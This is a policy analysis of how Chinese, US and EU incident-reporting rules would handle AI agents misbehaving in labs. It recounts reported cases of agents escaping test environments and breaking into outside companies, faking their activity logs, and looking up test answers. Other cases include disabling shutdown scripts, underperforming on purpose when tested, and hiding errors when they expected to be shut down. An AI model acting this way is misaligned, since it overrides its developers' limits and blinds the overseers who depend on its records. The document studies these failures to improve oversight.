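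China's cybersecurity incident measures bind both the developer and the victim, since both operate networks. But each has to report only harm to its own network, so damage to the victim's network does not count toward the developer's thresholds. The victim would have to report if its own losses or the amount of personal data exposed were large enough. That was uncertain in the real case, because when KQED published its account, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

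The developer might have to report on its own systems, because OpenAI's agents moved through the company's research network before they reached the internet. But agents that pass through a network and leave it working may not damage it enough to reach the reporting thresholds. A developer could therefore know that its agents had broken into another company and still not be required to report anything to the cyberspace office.

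The police would be more likely to hear about a break-in by an AI agent, because the victim would certainly suspect a crime and have to report it to them. The developer has the same duty but might conclude that no crime had occurred because no person had intended the intrusion.

The authorities would then have one report about an attack by an unidentified AI agent. They would know more than in the hospital example, where the victim had no way of knowing that AI was involved, but they would still have to find out whose agent it was. The company best placed to tell them might have no duty to do so. If the victim were in another country, as Hugging Face would be if the developer were Chinese, the Chinese authorities might not even get the victim's report.

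In April 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics review, which do apply inside laboratories. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need an additional review by experts. A good committee might have asked how the developer planned to contain its agents. But the review takes place before the project starts, so it cannot reveal what goes wrong during the project.

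### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

No deaths or injuries were reported, so only the clause on a model deceiving its developer could have applied. Arnold and Llerena examined that clause in July and doubted that the case met all of its conditions.

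They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might just have used every available means to solve their task, and nothing public then showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, a METR report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue, but the Office of Emergency Services had stated its position before the report came out.

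The law's exception covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the case arguably falls outside the exception, and their reading follows the text more closely.

The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an event with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm that the law describes. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both kinds of conduct are on SB 53's list. The harm was limited, but a lawyer could argue that agents able to do this to Hugging Face could do it to a power company. That would depend on how strong the isolation was, what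 instructions the agents had and how hard it was to stop them.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes the duty to report depend on facts that only a report would bring out. They would rather require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures, and let regulators adjust the list of reportable events as they learn. Illinois has adopted the same definition, so the problem extends beyond California and New York.

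Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI informed the office anyway, since California keeps individual reports confidential. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could mean many different agencies. If OpenAI treated the escape as relevant to catastrophic risk, it may also have had to mention the episode in its regular summary of risks from internal use.

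The public disclosures did have consequences. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, Mission Local reports. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible State Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The Hugging Face case cannot show whether companies are complying, because a company can follow SB 53 fully and have nothing to report.

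### What the EU learned

OpenAI did report the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Its first contact was informal. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, quotes Commission officials as saying on July 31 that OpenAI had informed them before its incident became public. They said Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside companies during tests, had done the same. In September a spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received a formal incident report from OpenAI, but he would not say when.

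It is less clear that the law required this report. Nobody died, and the intrusion into Hugging Face would be hard to describe as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It could still count as a "serious incident" if it seriously harmed property, or if it exposed personal data in breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the case was reportable but future ones may not be. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the voluntary Code of Practice, and its rule on cybersecurity breaches may explain OpenAI's report better than the Act's definition of a serious incident.

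Some lawyers think the Act's exclusion for testing covers the whole incident. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a laboratory model would come under the law when it escaped. A Chinese developer with models on the EU market could also have to report an incident to Brussels that it need not report to Beijing. No court has tested this reading, and companies have good reason to contest it.

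OpenAI seems to have used a narrower standard for what counts as serious. It did not formally report two earlier episodes, both of which outside researchers revealed.

| Incident | Time | Who noticed or revealed it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| German website DseWiki | May 11 to July 2 | Outside researchers | No |
| Software registry RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | No, as of September 18 |
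| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | Yes |

DseWiki is a site that German developers write together. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, which used the site to post results, links and hints for later agents. Some also probed the site for security flaws. ABC Color links this episode to the report that the Commission confirmed. Euractiv later found that OpenAI had not reported the episode, so the confirmed report was probably about Hugging Face. In the RubyGems case, researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

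These two episodes began about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. A defaced hobby site alone is a weak reason to call a regulator, but a duty to report near misses could have given an authority time to ask how OpenAI was containing its agents. No one knows whether those questions would have prevented the July attack. METR and Redwood could not say much about what OpenAI should have done earlier, because their access covered only June 26 to July 13 and they had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

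The AI Office has been able to ask for more. In late August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests are legally binding, and that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. On November 6 the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

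In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A broader reporting trigger would have covered the German website case if OpenAI knew about it, but a company cannot report what an agent does when nobody is monitoring it.

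### A Chinese model in an American test

According to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), the American cybersecurity company Frontier Security ran the test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from its test environment, using free software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). News reports in August 2026 misleadingly said that the environment belonged to AISI. AISI was not involved in the test, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI was separate.

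Frontier gave Kimi K3 a set of cybersecurity challenges. The model found that it could reach GitHub, a website where developers store code, and it downloaded the test's official files and searched them for solutions. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Frontier said it had not meant to allow internet access and called this a leak in the software. AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the tool. The environment allowed some outside connections, including to GitHub.

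If AISI is right, Kimi K3 used a connection that the testers had left open and did not break through anything. That would make the case reward hacking of the kind DeepSeek saw in its own agents. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that the model lacks the internal guardrails of its rivals and is "a very good hacking model." The test is weak evidence for his conclusion. Looking up answers takes little hacking skill, and Kimi K3 did not attack anyone, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company for the same purpose, although their filters were off.

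None of the four sets of rules required anyone to report the episode. Moonshot offers its model to the public in China, but downloading public files is neither illegal content nor illegal use, and Moonshot did not run the test. Frontier did not develop the model, so the American and European duties did not apply to it. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, so many who discover how it behaves will be outsiders like Frontier, who have no duty to report and may have no contact at Moonshot or the CAC.

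The Chinese authorities could read about the test in the news. Moonshot did not immediately comment to Bloomberg, and neither Bloomberg's story nor Ticong's mentions a response from Chinese officials. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article from mid-September, refers to the test but also gives no official Chinese reaction. Officials may have spoken to Moonshot privately. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the Reuters article would have been misinformed, because it repeats the incorrect claim that Kimi K3 bypassed an AISI environment. AISI complained that Frontier had offered no evidence, and a report with the test's settings and logs attached could have settled the matter quickly.

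### OpenClaw and the agencies that issued warnings

The Chinese state reacted much more visibly to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers or on rented cloud servers. It can act on a user's behalf, so the user can lose data or money if it makes a mistake. AI Safety in China records that several bodies responded after OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026.

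| Time | Body | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | MIIT's National Vulnerability Database | Warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions |
| Mid-March | CNCERT | Warned of web pages with hidden instructions that make the agent leak data, misread user intentions, malicious plugins and known vulnerabilities |
| A week later | Ministry of State Security | Published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," which warned that the agent could spread misinformation |
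| Later in spring | CNCERT | Issued separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers |
| Later in spring | TC260 | Drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the agent securely |

The first warnings came from bodies that deal with software flaws and cyberattacks. Only the Ministry of State Security's concern about misinformation had much to do with content. The CAC, which regulates content, took part through its technical branch, CNCERT, and not through the duty to report illegal output.

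This division of labor makes sense because a leaked password is not prohibited speech, and Article 14 applies only when a provider discovers a problem in its own service. When someone runs OpenClaw at home, the company whose model powers it may see the requests and answers but not the files that the agent deletes. A vulnerability database avoids this problem because it collects flaws in products no matter who runs them. A flaw can also justify a warning before anyone is harmed, which is the closest the Chinese system comes to handling near misses.

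CNCERT's list also includes agents misreading what their users want. This problem comes from the model's behavior rather than from a software flaw or an attack, which makes it close to misalignment. A security agency was therefore willing to warn the public about an agent's conduct, at least when the cause was an ordinary misunderstanding.

However, these were warnings from the government to the public. AI Safety in China does not describe any company reporting OpenClaw's problems to an agency, and the agencies may not have needed such reports, because anyone can download the program and examine it. Nobody outside a laboratory could have examined ROME or the agents in OpenAI's test this way. The case is good evidence that Chinese agencies can act on a risky agent once they know about it, but it shows little about how they would discover a hidden one.

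Cloud companies may be able to help because they can see traffic from agents running on their servers, much as Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected ROME's. The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, has made cloud companies the focus of its work on OpenClaw and is collecting good practices and running security tests.

### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, these list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

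The Straits Times does not define "operational loss of control." The phrase appears in a list of technical faults, which suggests it means an agent that misbehaves in everyday use rather than an AI that permanently escapes human control. The attack on Hugging Face would easily fit the phrase, but it is uncertain whether the guidelines apply to an agent that a company is only testing.

The guidelines are therefore the Chinese text that comes closest to naming this kind of failure, but they do not appear to create a duty to report it. The Straits Times mentions no duty to inform an authority when an agent misbehaves, and no deadline or penalty. A developer that caught an agent attacking another company, blocked it and repaired the damage would have followed the guidelines, and the CAC might never learn of the attack.

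Better detection would still be valuable, and Chinese researchers are working on it. AI Safety in China describes a system from Tianjin University called AIR, which monitors an agent, contains failures and writes new rules to stop them recurring. It succeeded in more than 90% of cases in the researchers' tests, but those results may not hold for agents that hide what they do. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learn to disguise their misconduct as legitimate work. In another study, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. OpenAI's agents had also faked logs, so a developer that relies on an agent's own records may miss the worst cases.

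### Standards for agents

Technical standards could turn the guidelines' broad aims into specific requirements. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 security threats. Most are practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorized tool use, and failures that spread between systems. The proposed remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so TC260 has given some thought to loss of control.

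The report proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them over the next one to two years. A basic security framework for agents comes first, and AI Safety in China expects it to be the earliest to appear. A national standard on the subject was already being drafted that spring.

AI Safety in China does not say whether the agent framework will be a mandatory national standard, which companies must obey, or only a recommended one. A mandatory standard would carry more weight than TC260's emergency response guide, which companies can legally ignore, but its effect on reporting would depend on what it required. The other priorities that AI Safety in China names are security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of their uses, and they do not include reporting incidents to the authorities.

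## Whether the monitoring system could be turned to catastrophic risk

China's content rules have created a large system for testing and monitoring AI. Companies test their chatbots before launch, screen what users type and keep response teams ready. Officials can delay a launch until they are satisfied. Some researchers argue that China could use this system against catastrophic risks without building a new one.

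### The argument

Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed case. They begin with China's Emergency Response Law, which has four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and recovering. "Emergency response" in this sense therefore includes a lot of work before anything has gone wrong. China has used these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents, and TC260's emergency response guide for generative AI follows them too.

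For AI, they propose to fill the first two phases with frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer plans for emergencies and commits in writing to test its models for dangerous capabilities and apply set safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires stronger security for models that cross its thresholds for helping to build weapons of mass destruction or doing AI research autonomously. Because the commitments have the form "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place," people who disagree about how soon X will arrive can still agree on Y. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

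Zhang and colleagues would make two additions to model filing, the procedure that a public chatbot must complete before launch:

- Among its filing documents, the company would include a frontier safety policy with several thresholds above the model's current abilities, and the precautions planned for each.
- Besides testing for the national standard's 31 risks, the company would test for catastrophic risks and report the results. It might use a set of tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, has already developed.

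A model would have to pass these tests to enter the registry. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves or leave them to developers, as California does.

Zhang and colleagues concede that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, but they see the national standard's numerical pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to set demanding technical tests. If the government can make companies prove that their chatbots will not praise separatism, it could presumably also make them check whether those chatbots can help design a virus.

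Concordia AI makes a weaker claim in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. It expects only that the emergency response guide will build capacity that China could use later. That prediction could be right even if the present system would miss every case in this report.

Both versions assume that the state has the authority to demand such tests and that its monitoring techniques would work on the new risks. They also assume that China's leaders want this and that somebody has the skill to do it.

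### Whether the state has the authority

Model filing shows that it does for public chatbots. Officials can also act quickly without a special AI law. Zhang and colleagues note that when the agent program OpenClaw spread in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies over concerns about data security.

However, this authority applies mostly when a company offers a service to the public. A developer that keeps a model for its own research never files it, so a safety policy required for filing would not apply. Under the proposal, ROME's developers would have had to test a finished model for dangerous capabilities before launching it as a public service, but they still would not have had to tell anyone that it had mined cryptocurrency during training. The proposal would therefore do much more to reveal dangerous capabilities than misconduct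 in the laboratory.

The rules also leave a gap for models whose weights are published. In a 2025 *Science* article, summarized by AI Safety in China, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts write that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt research and open-sourcing. The group includes the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They present the exemptions as good for innovation, but suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can repair every copy of an open model. If a regulator learns of a danger after the weights are published, it can warn people but cannot recall the model.

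Defenders of the proposal could answer, probably correctly, that the Chinese state's influence goes well beyond the wording of its rules, and that Moonshot or DeepSeek would be unlikely to publish weights against the CAC's express wishes. But the state has so far made little use of this influence. In July 2026, the leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to keep their weights closed, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions.

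Frontier safety policies could extend to unreleased models if they included a duty to inform the government, as some American policies do. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to notify a US government body about models that need more than its second level of security, and Google DeepMind will share information with authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level. Both commitments apply even if no one has been harmed.

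Voluntary policies are not a reliable way to achieve this. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI joined 17 others in promising to publish safety frameworks. None of the three has done so, nor have five of the other signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its policy by dropping a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put the requirements into binding rules, and the record supports their conclusion.

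### Which monitoring techniques carry over

Much of what companies do to control content would also help against catastrophic risks. The table compares what Chinese rules and guidance already call for with what would still be missing.

| Task | Already in the rules or guidance | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Catching requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Keyword lists, classifiers and monitoring staff | Filters and test cases designed by weapons and security specialists |
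| Stopping a dangerous service | Response teams, drills, and procedures for suspending a service | A plan for an agent that has left the company's own systems |
| Passing a warning upward | Severity levels and notification of regulators | A level for dangers that have not yet caused harm |
| Measuring what a model can do | Questions that the model should refuse | Tests that get past the refusals |
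| Detecting deception | Almost nothing | Comparison of the model's claims with independent records |
| Watching what agents do | Monitoring of system traffic | Complete records of agents' actions that the agents cannot alter |

Logging, escalation and emergency shutdown carry over most easily because they work much the same way for any danger. A team that can take a chatbot offline at night over a political scandal can also do so over a nerve agent recipe. Filters need more adaptation, since a question about an uncommon chemical may come from a student or a poisoner and may not contain any word on the filter's list. But similar monitoring has worked elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI, which has found and stopped automated scams, influence operations and malware campaigns by watching how people used its models.

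These methods depend on suspicious text, so they cannot measure a capability that no user has tried to elicit, and they will miss most deception. Monitoring an agent requires recording its commands, network connections and file changes, preferably somewhere the agent cannot access, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs.

The company that runs the computers could do some of this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that authorities and computing providers watch data centers for signs that a model is copying itself without permission, and that providers cut off its hardware if necessary. This is realistic because Alibaba Cloud's firewall was the first to detect ROME's unusual traffic. It would work less well against a model that does damage through ordinary-looking requests.

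### How a rare warning gets lost

Adding weapons to an existing content filter may seem like a cheap solution. A calculation with invented numbers shows why it could disappoint.

Suppose a popular chatbot handles 100 million exchanges a day, and in ten of them a user gets serious help with a weapon. The company's general filter flags 0.1% of all exchanges, or 100,000 a day, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. Most of the flagged exchanges involve politics, pornography or insults, or are false alarms.

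1. The filter produces about 100,000 flags a day, and nine of them are dangerous. That is one in roughly 11,000.
2. The company has 100 reviewers who can each check 200 flags a day. Together they check 20,000, or a fifth of the total.
3. If they choose the flags at random, they will see fewer than two of the ten dangerous exchanges.
4. An individual reviewer will meet one about every 11 working weeks, after reading some 11,000 other flags, and then has to recognize it.

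The filter in this example catches 90% of dangerous exchanges, but these are so rare that other flags far outnumber them, even at a low rate. If the company also passed every confirmed violation to the CAC, officials there would have to search for the dangerous exchanges again, this time among reports from many companies.

Suppose the company also adds a separate filter only for weapons. This filter catches fewer dangerous exchanges, eight of the ten, but it flags only one harmless exchange in 100,000. It would produce about 1,000 flags a day, of which one in 126 would be dangerous. Eleven specialists could read them all, even at half the speed of the ordinary reviewers. The company would see eight dangerous exchanges a day instead of fewer than two, with a small fraction of the staff.

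The real numbers could be very different, and companies do not have to choose flags at random. A company that already ranks its flags by severity would do better than the first calculation suggests, but only if the ranking puts weapons near the top, and the national standard's 31 categories do not mention weapons. Warnings about catastrophic risk therefore need their own queue, both in the company and at the regulator.

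A separate queue would still not help with a model that lies about its work, because neither filter would flag the lie.

### Whether China's leaders want this

Chinese leaders have called for monitoring of dangerous AI in increasingly direct language. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security among its dangers. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, that China should set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response," as Zhang and colleagues quote him. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control," according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had no particular reason to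 include contrary evidence.

China's regulators have become more specific too. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, warned that some frontier models had broken out of their test environments and gained access to real systems. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she also said the main danger had shifted from harmful content to autonomous actions. Her point is close to outsiders' criticism of China's reporting rules, which her agency enforces.

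The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 updates every year under the CAC's guidance, has changed in the same direction. According to The Straits Times, version 1.0 (2024) mentioned a possible future in which AI obtained resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. Version 2.0 (2025) added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

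Version 3.0, released in September 2026, treats loss of control as something that has begun to show up in practice. It has an entry for models whose behavior departs from expectations, for example by taking system permissions without authorization, deceiving evaluators or hiding their real abilities. In a separate box, TC260 describes reported cases in which models:

- disabled a shutdown script so they could continue a task
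- performed worse on purpose, or disguised what they had done, after noticing that they were in a test
- escaped from isolation and broke into outside systems to improve their scores

The preface adds a concern that AI might improve itself faster than people can predict or control. The Framework also calls for research on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It therefore describes failures that the reporting rules miss.

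Some specialists doubt that the leadership means the same thing by control as Western safety researchers do. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi's explicit mention of loss of control was new, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about misalignment. A 2025 report by the state research academy CAICT gives some support to her caution. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked loss of control from highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

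Other statements focus on foreign threats. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, urged the country to quickly create a system to prevent and control AI risks. But in September he was writing about the threat that American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. A system designed around that threat might concentrate on foreign attacks and pay little attention to failures inside Chinese laboratories. Fear of foreign attacks is a weaker explanation for Version 3.0 of the Framework, which describes deception and resistance to shutdown as risks of AI models in general.

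A more serious objection is that none of these documents creates a duty to report. Speeches set priorities, the emergency plan is addressed mainly to government, and the Framework is guidance. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman described version 3.0 as setting out recommendations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to issue further binding rules and instead relied on annual updates to the Framework. A laboratory that found its model hiding its abilities could legally keep this secret, even though the Framework describes that exact problem.

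Guidance in China often comes before binding rules. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), suggest that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote that she expected Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that China's requirements for foundation models were still modest.

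But a warning that appears in guidance can also be left out of the later standard. Zhang and colleagues cite TC260's 2024 passage on long-term risks as a precedent for their proposal. It is one, but TC260 considered risks such as self-copying models and biological weapons and then finished a standard without them. The political will to prevent loss of control now looks real, but there is much less evidence of a will to make laboratories report early signs of it.

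### Who would run the tests

The CAC would struggle to take on this work alone. Lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling with the number of filings and outsourcing some of its tests, which mostly concerned content. Checking whether a model can plan a network attack takes longer than testing content and requires people who could plan one themselves.

Even with political support, a domestic reporting system would need agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that talks between the US and China will achieve little without such agencies. If a developer reported that its model had deliberately failed a test, someone at the receiving agency would need to know what to ask next.

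China does have people who could do this, but they work in several places:

- CAICT has tested 15 coding models for their usefulness to attackers, which makes it a natural choice for cyber risks.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory has the broadest experience with catastrophic risks. It tested 21 models for the tendency to copy themselves without control, and over half showed it, according to AI Safety in China. With Concordia AI, it has also proposed "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that a model should not cross.
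- The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, has well-known scientists among its leaders. MIRI names Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who have all expressed concern about superhuman AI.
- TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, as AI Safety in China records, which could write the test standards.

The Interim Measures give inspection powers to government departments, not research institutes, so the CAC would have to commission the institutes or form joint teams with them. It could also accept assessments that developers pay for, since The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards already allow developers to hire outside assessors. That would save the CAC work, but an assessor hired by the developer may hesitate to report a bad result.

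The workload is also smaller than one would expect from the number of filings, because very few companies in China train models near the frontier. Concordia AI's survey of risk evaluations covered 13 developers. If only their most capable models needed the new tests, a few dozen specialists might be enough to run them, although this is a rough guess.

Foreign test results could also help. American and British government testers have already measured Kimi K3's hacking skills. But Wang complained in her September warning that other countries publish misleading tests to discredit rival models, Global Times reports. Some foreign tests may deserve that criticism, as the dispute over Kimi K3's supposed escape suggests, though an agency that distrusts all of them will have to repeat the testing itself.

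Even skilled, well-funded and well-staffed testers may learn very little from a reassuring result if a model can detect when it is being tested and deliberately underperform. TC260 warns that such behavior undermines safety evaluation. Testers would then need the developer's records of how the model behaved during training, when it had less reason to underperform. China's rules do not require developers to hand over those records for an unreleased model.

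### The smallest set of legal changes

The weakest assumption in the argument is about authority, because the existing powers do not extend to laboratories or published weights. The staffing problem is serious but manageable. Four changes would close most of the legal gaps:

1. **Cover unreleased models.** The research exclusion in the Interim Measures would stay for ordinary work but would no longer apply to reporting by frontier developers. It would cover models in training, in testing and in internal use.
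2. **Add a trigger that does not depend on content or harm.** Developers would have to report when a model gains unauthorized access to a system, resists being stopped, deceives the people overseeing it, or crosses a set threshold for a dangerous capability.
3. **Require developers to look.** They would test their most capable models with the safeguards off, before launching a service or publishing weights, and keep records of agents' actions out of the agents' reach.
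4. **Name a recipient and a deadline.** Reports would go to a technical team with its own queue, perhaps at CNCERT, and the team would need the CAC's power to suspend a service or stop a release.

The second change needs limits, or it would again produce too many reports. On a training platform as large as DeepSeek's, a separate report for each agent that peeked at an answer would make the important cases hard to find. Developers could have four hours to report events that affect outside systems, the same deadline that already applies to most cybersecurity incidents. For minor cheating and for deception that testers had provoked, a summary every three months would be enough. California already uses that interval for assessments of internal risk.

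Under these rules, the ROME team would have had to file a report once it realized its model had opened a connection to an outside computer. The authority would have received a general account of the cheating by DeepSeek's agents. A Chinese company whose agents broke into another company would have to report the break-in itself, so the police would not have to trace an anonymous attack. The developer of a chatbot that could write working attack code would have had to measure that ability before release and report it if it crossed the threshold.

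A full frontier safety policy is not on this list because an authority can learn about a danger without one, through the test and the duty to report its result. The policy becomes valuable once the danger is known and everyone has to decide what to do, and Zhang and colleagues are right to want that decision made in advance. They acknowledge that such policies work best for risks that people can foresee and measure. The duty to report unexpected conduct would cover some of the other risks.

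The agencies that issued the Interim Measures could probably make most of these changes by amending them, and might cite the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law as support. A separate AI law could provide a firmer basis and heavier penalties, but it may take much longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 and 2024 that it was preparing a draft AI law. Its 2025 legislative plan referred only to advancing legislative work on AI's healthy development, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, argues that China's approach is evolving and has not stalled. A Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. Scholars were still offering proposals in October, when *AI Safety in China* covered several expert drafts.

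The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, the best-known of the earlier drafts, was written by a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to Zhang and colleagues, it would require providers to assess the risks of their models before and during deployment and to manage those risks through an established system. This resembles the third change on the list. But because the duty is tied to deployment, it might not cover a model like ROME, and no authority would learn of an assessment that stays in the company's files.

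Standards may arrive sooner. In January 2025, TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards to put its Framework into practice, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Such a standard could require companies to keep reliable records of agents' actions and to have a way to stop the agents. But a duty to report biological or chemical capabilities would fit better in the Interim Measures, next to Article 14, because a model can have those capabilities without acting as an agent.

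## Whether companies and officials would report candidly, and who would learn of it

Even a well-drafted reporting law can fail at two points. A company usually knows more about its model's failures than any official does, so the law depends on the company being willing to describe them honestly. The office that receives the report then has to get it to someone who can act on it.

### What a company risks by reporting

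A company that reports an unlawful answer under Article 14 of China's Interim Measures is in effect admitting that it produced unlawful content, because Article 9 holds a provider responsible as the producer of whatever its chatbot generates. The Interim Measures offer no leniency in return, though other Chinese rules do. The general law on administrative penalties provides for lighter treatment of people who confess to violations the authorities don't yet know about, and the cybersecurity incident measures can spare operators that took precautions and reported on time. But even a light penalty is worse than none, and a company can expect none if it doesn't report the problem and nobody else notices it.

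Suppose that reporting a failure costs a company 1 million yuan in penalties and lost business, while getting caught hiding it costs 5 million. A company that cares only about money will report if it puts the chance of getting caught above 20%. If leniency cuts the cost of reporting to 200,000 yuan, that threshold falls to 4%. The chance of discovery is fairly high for a banned answer, because users can take screenshots of it, but it may be close to zero for a model that misbehaved during training.

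Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which reduces the legal risk of reporting, though the AI Office can still investigate what happened. The Code also asks for a good deal of work after the first report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York exempt reports from their public records laws, which protects a company from bad publicity but not from action by the state's attorney general.

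A Chinese developer that reported a deceptive model would not be admitting to a content offense, so it might have less to fear from the law. It would still have to worry that officials would ask difficult questions at its next model filing and delay the launch.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees can make concealment riskier, because a company that hides a failure has to trust everyone who knows about it.

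California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection doesn't require an incident to have occurred, so an engineer in such a role could lawfully disclose a finding that the company may keep secret. New York's general labor law also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, which is less helpful when a worrying finding involves no breach.

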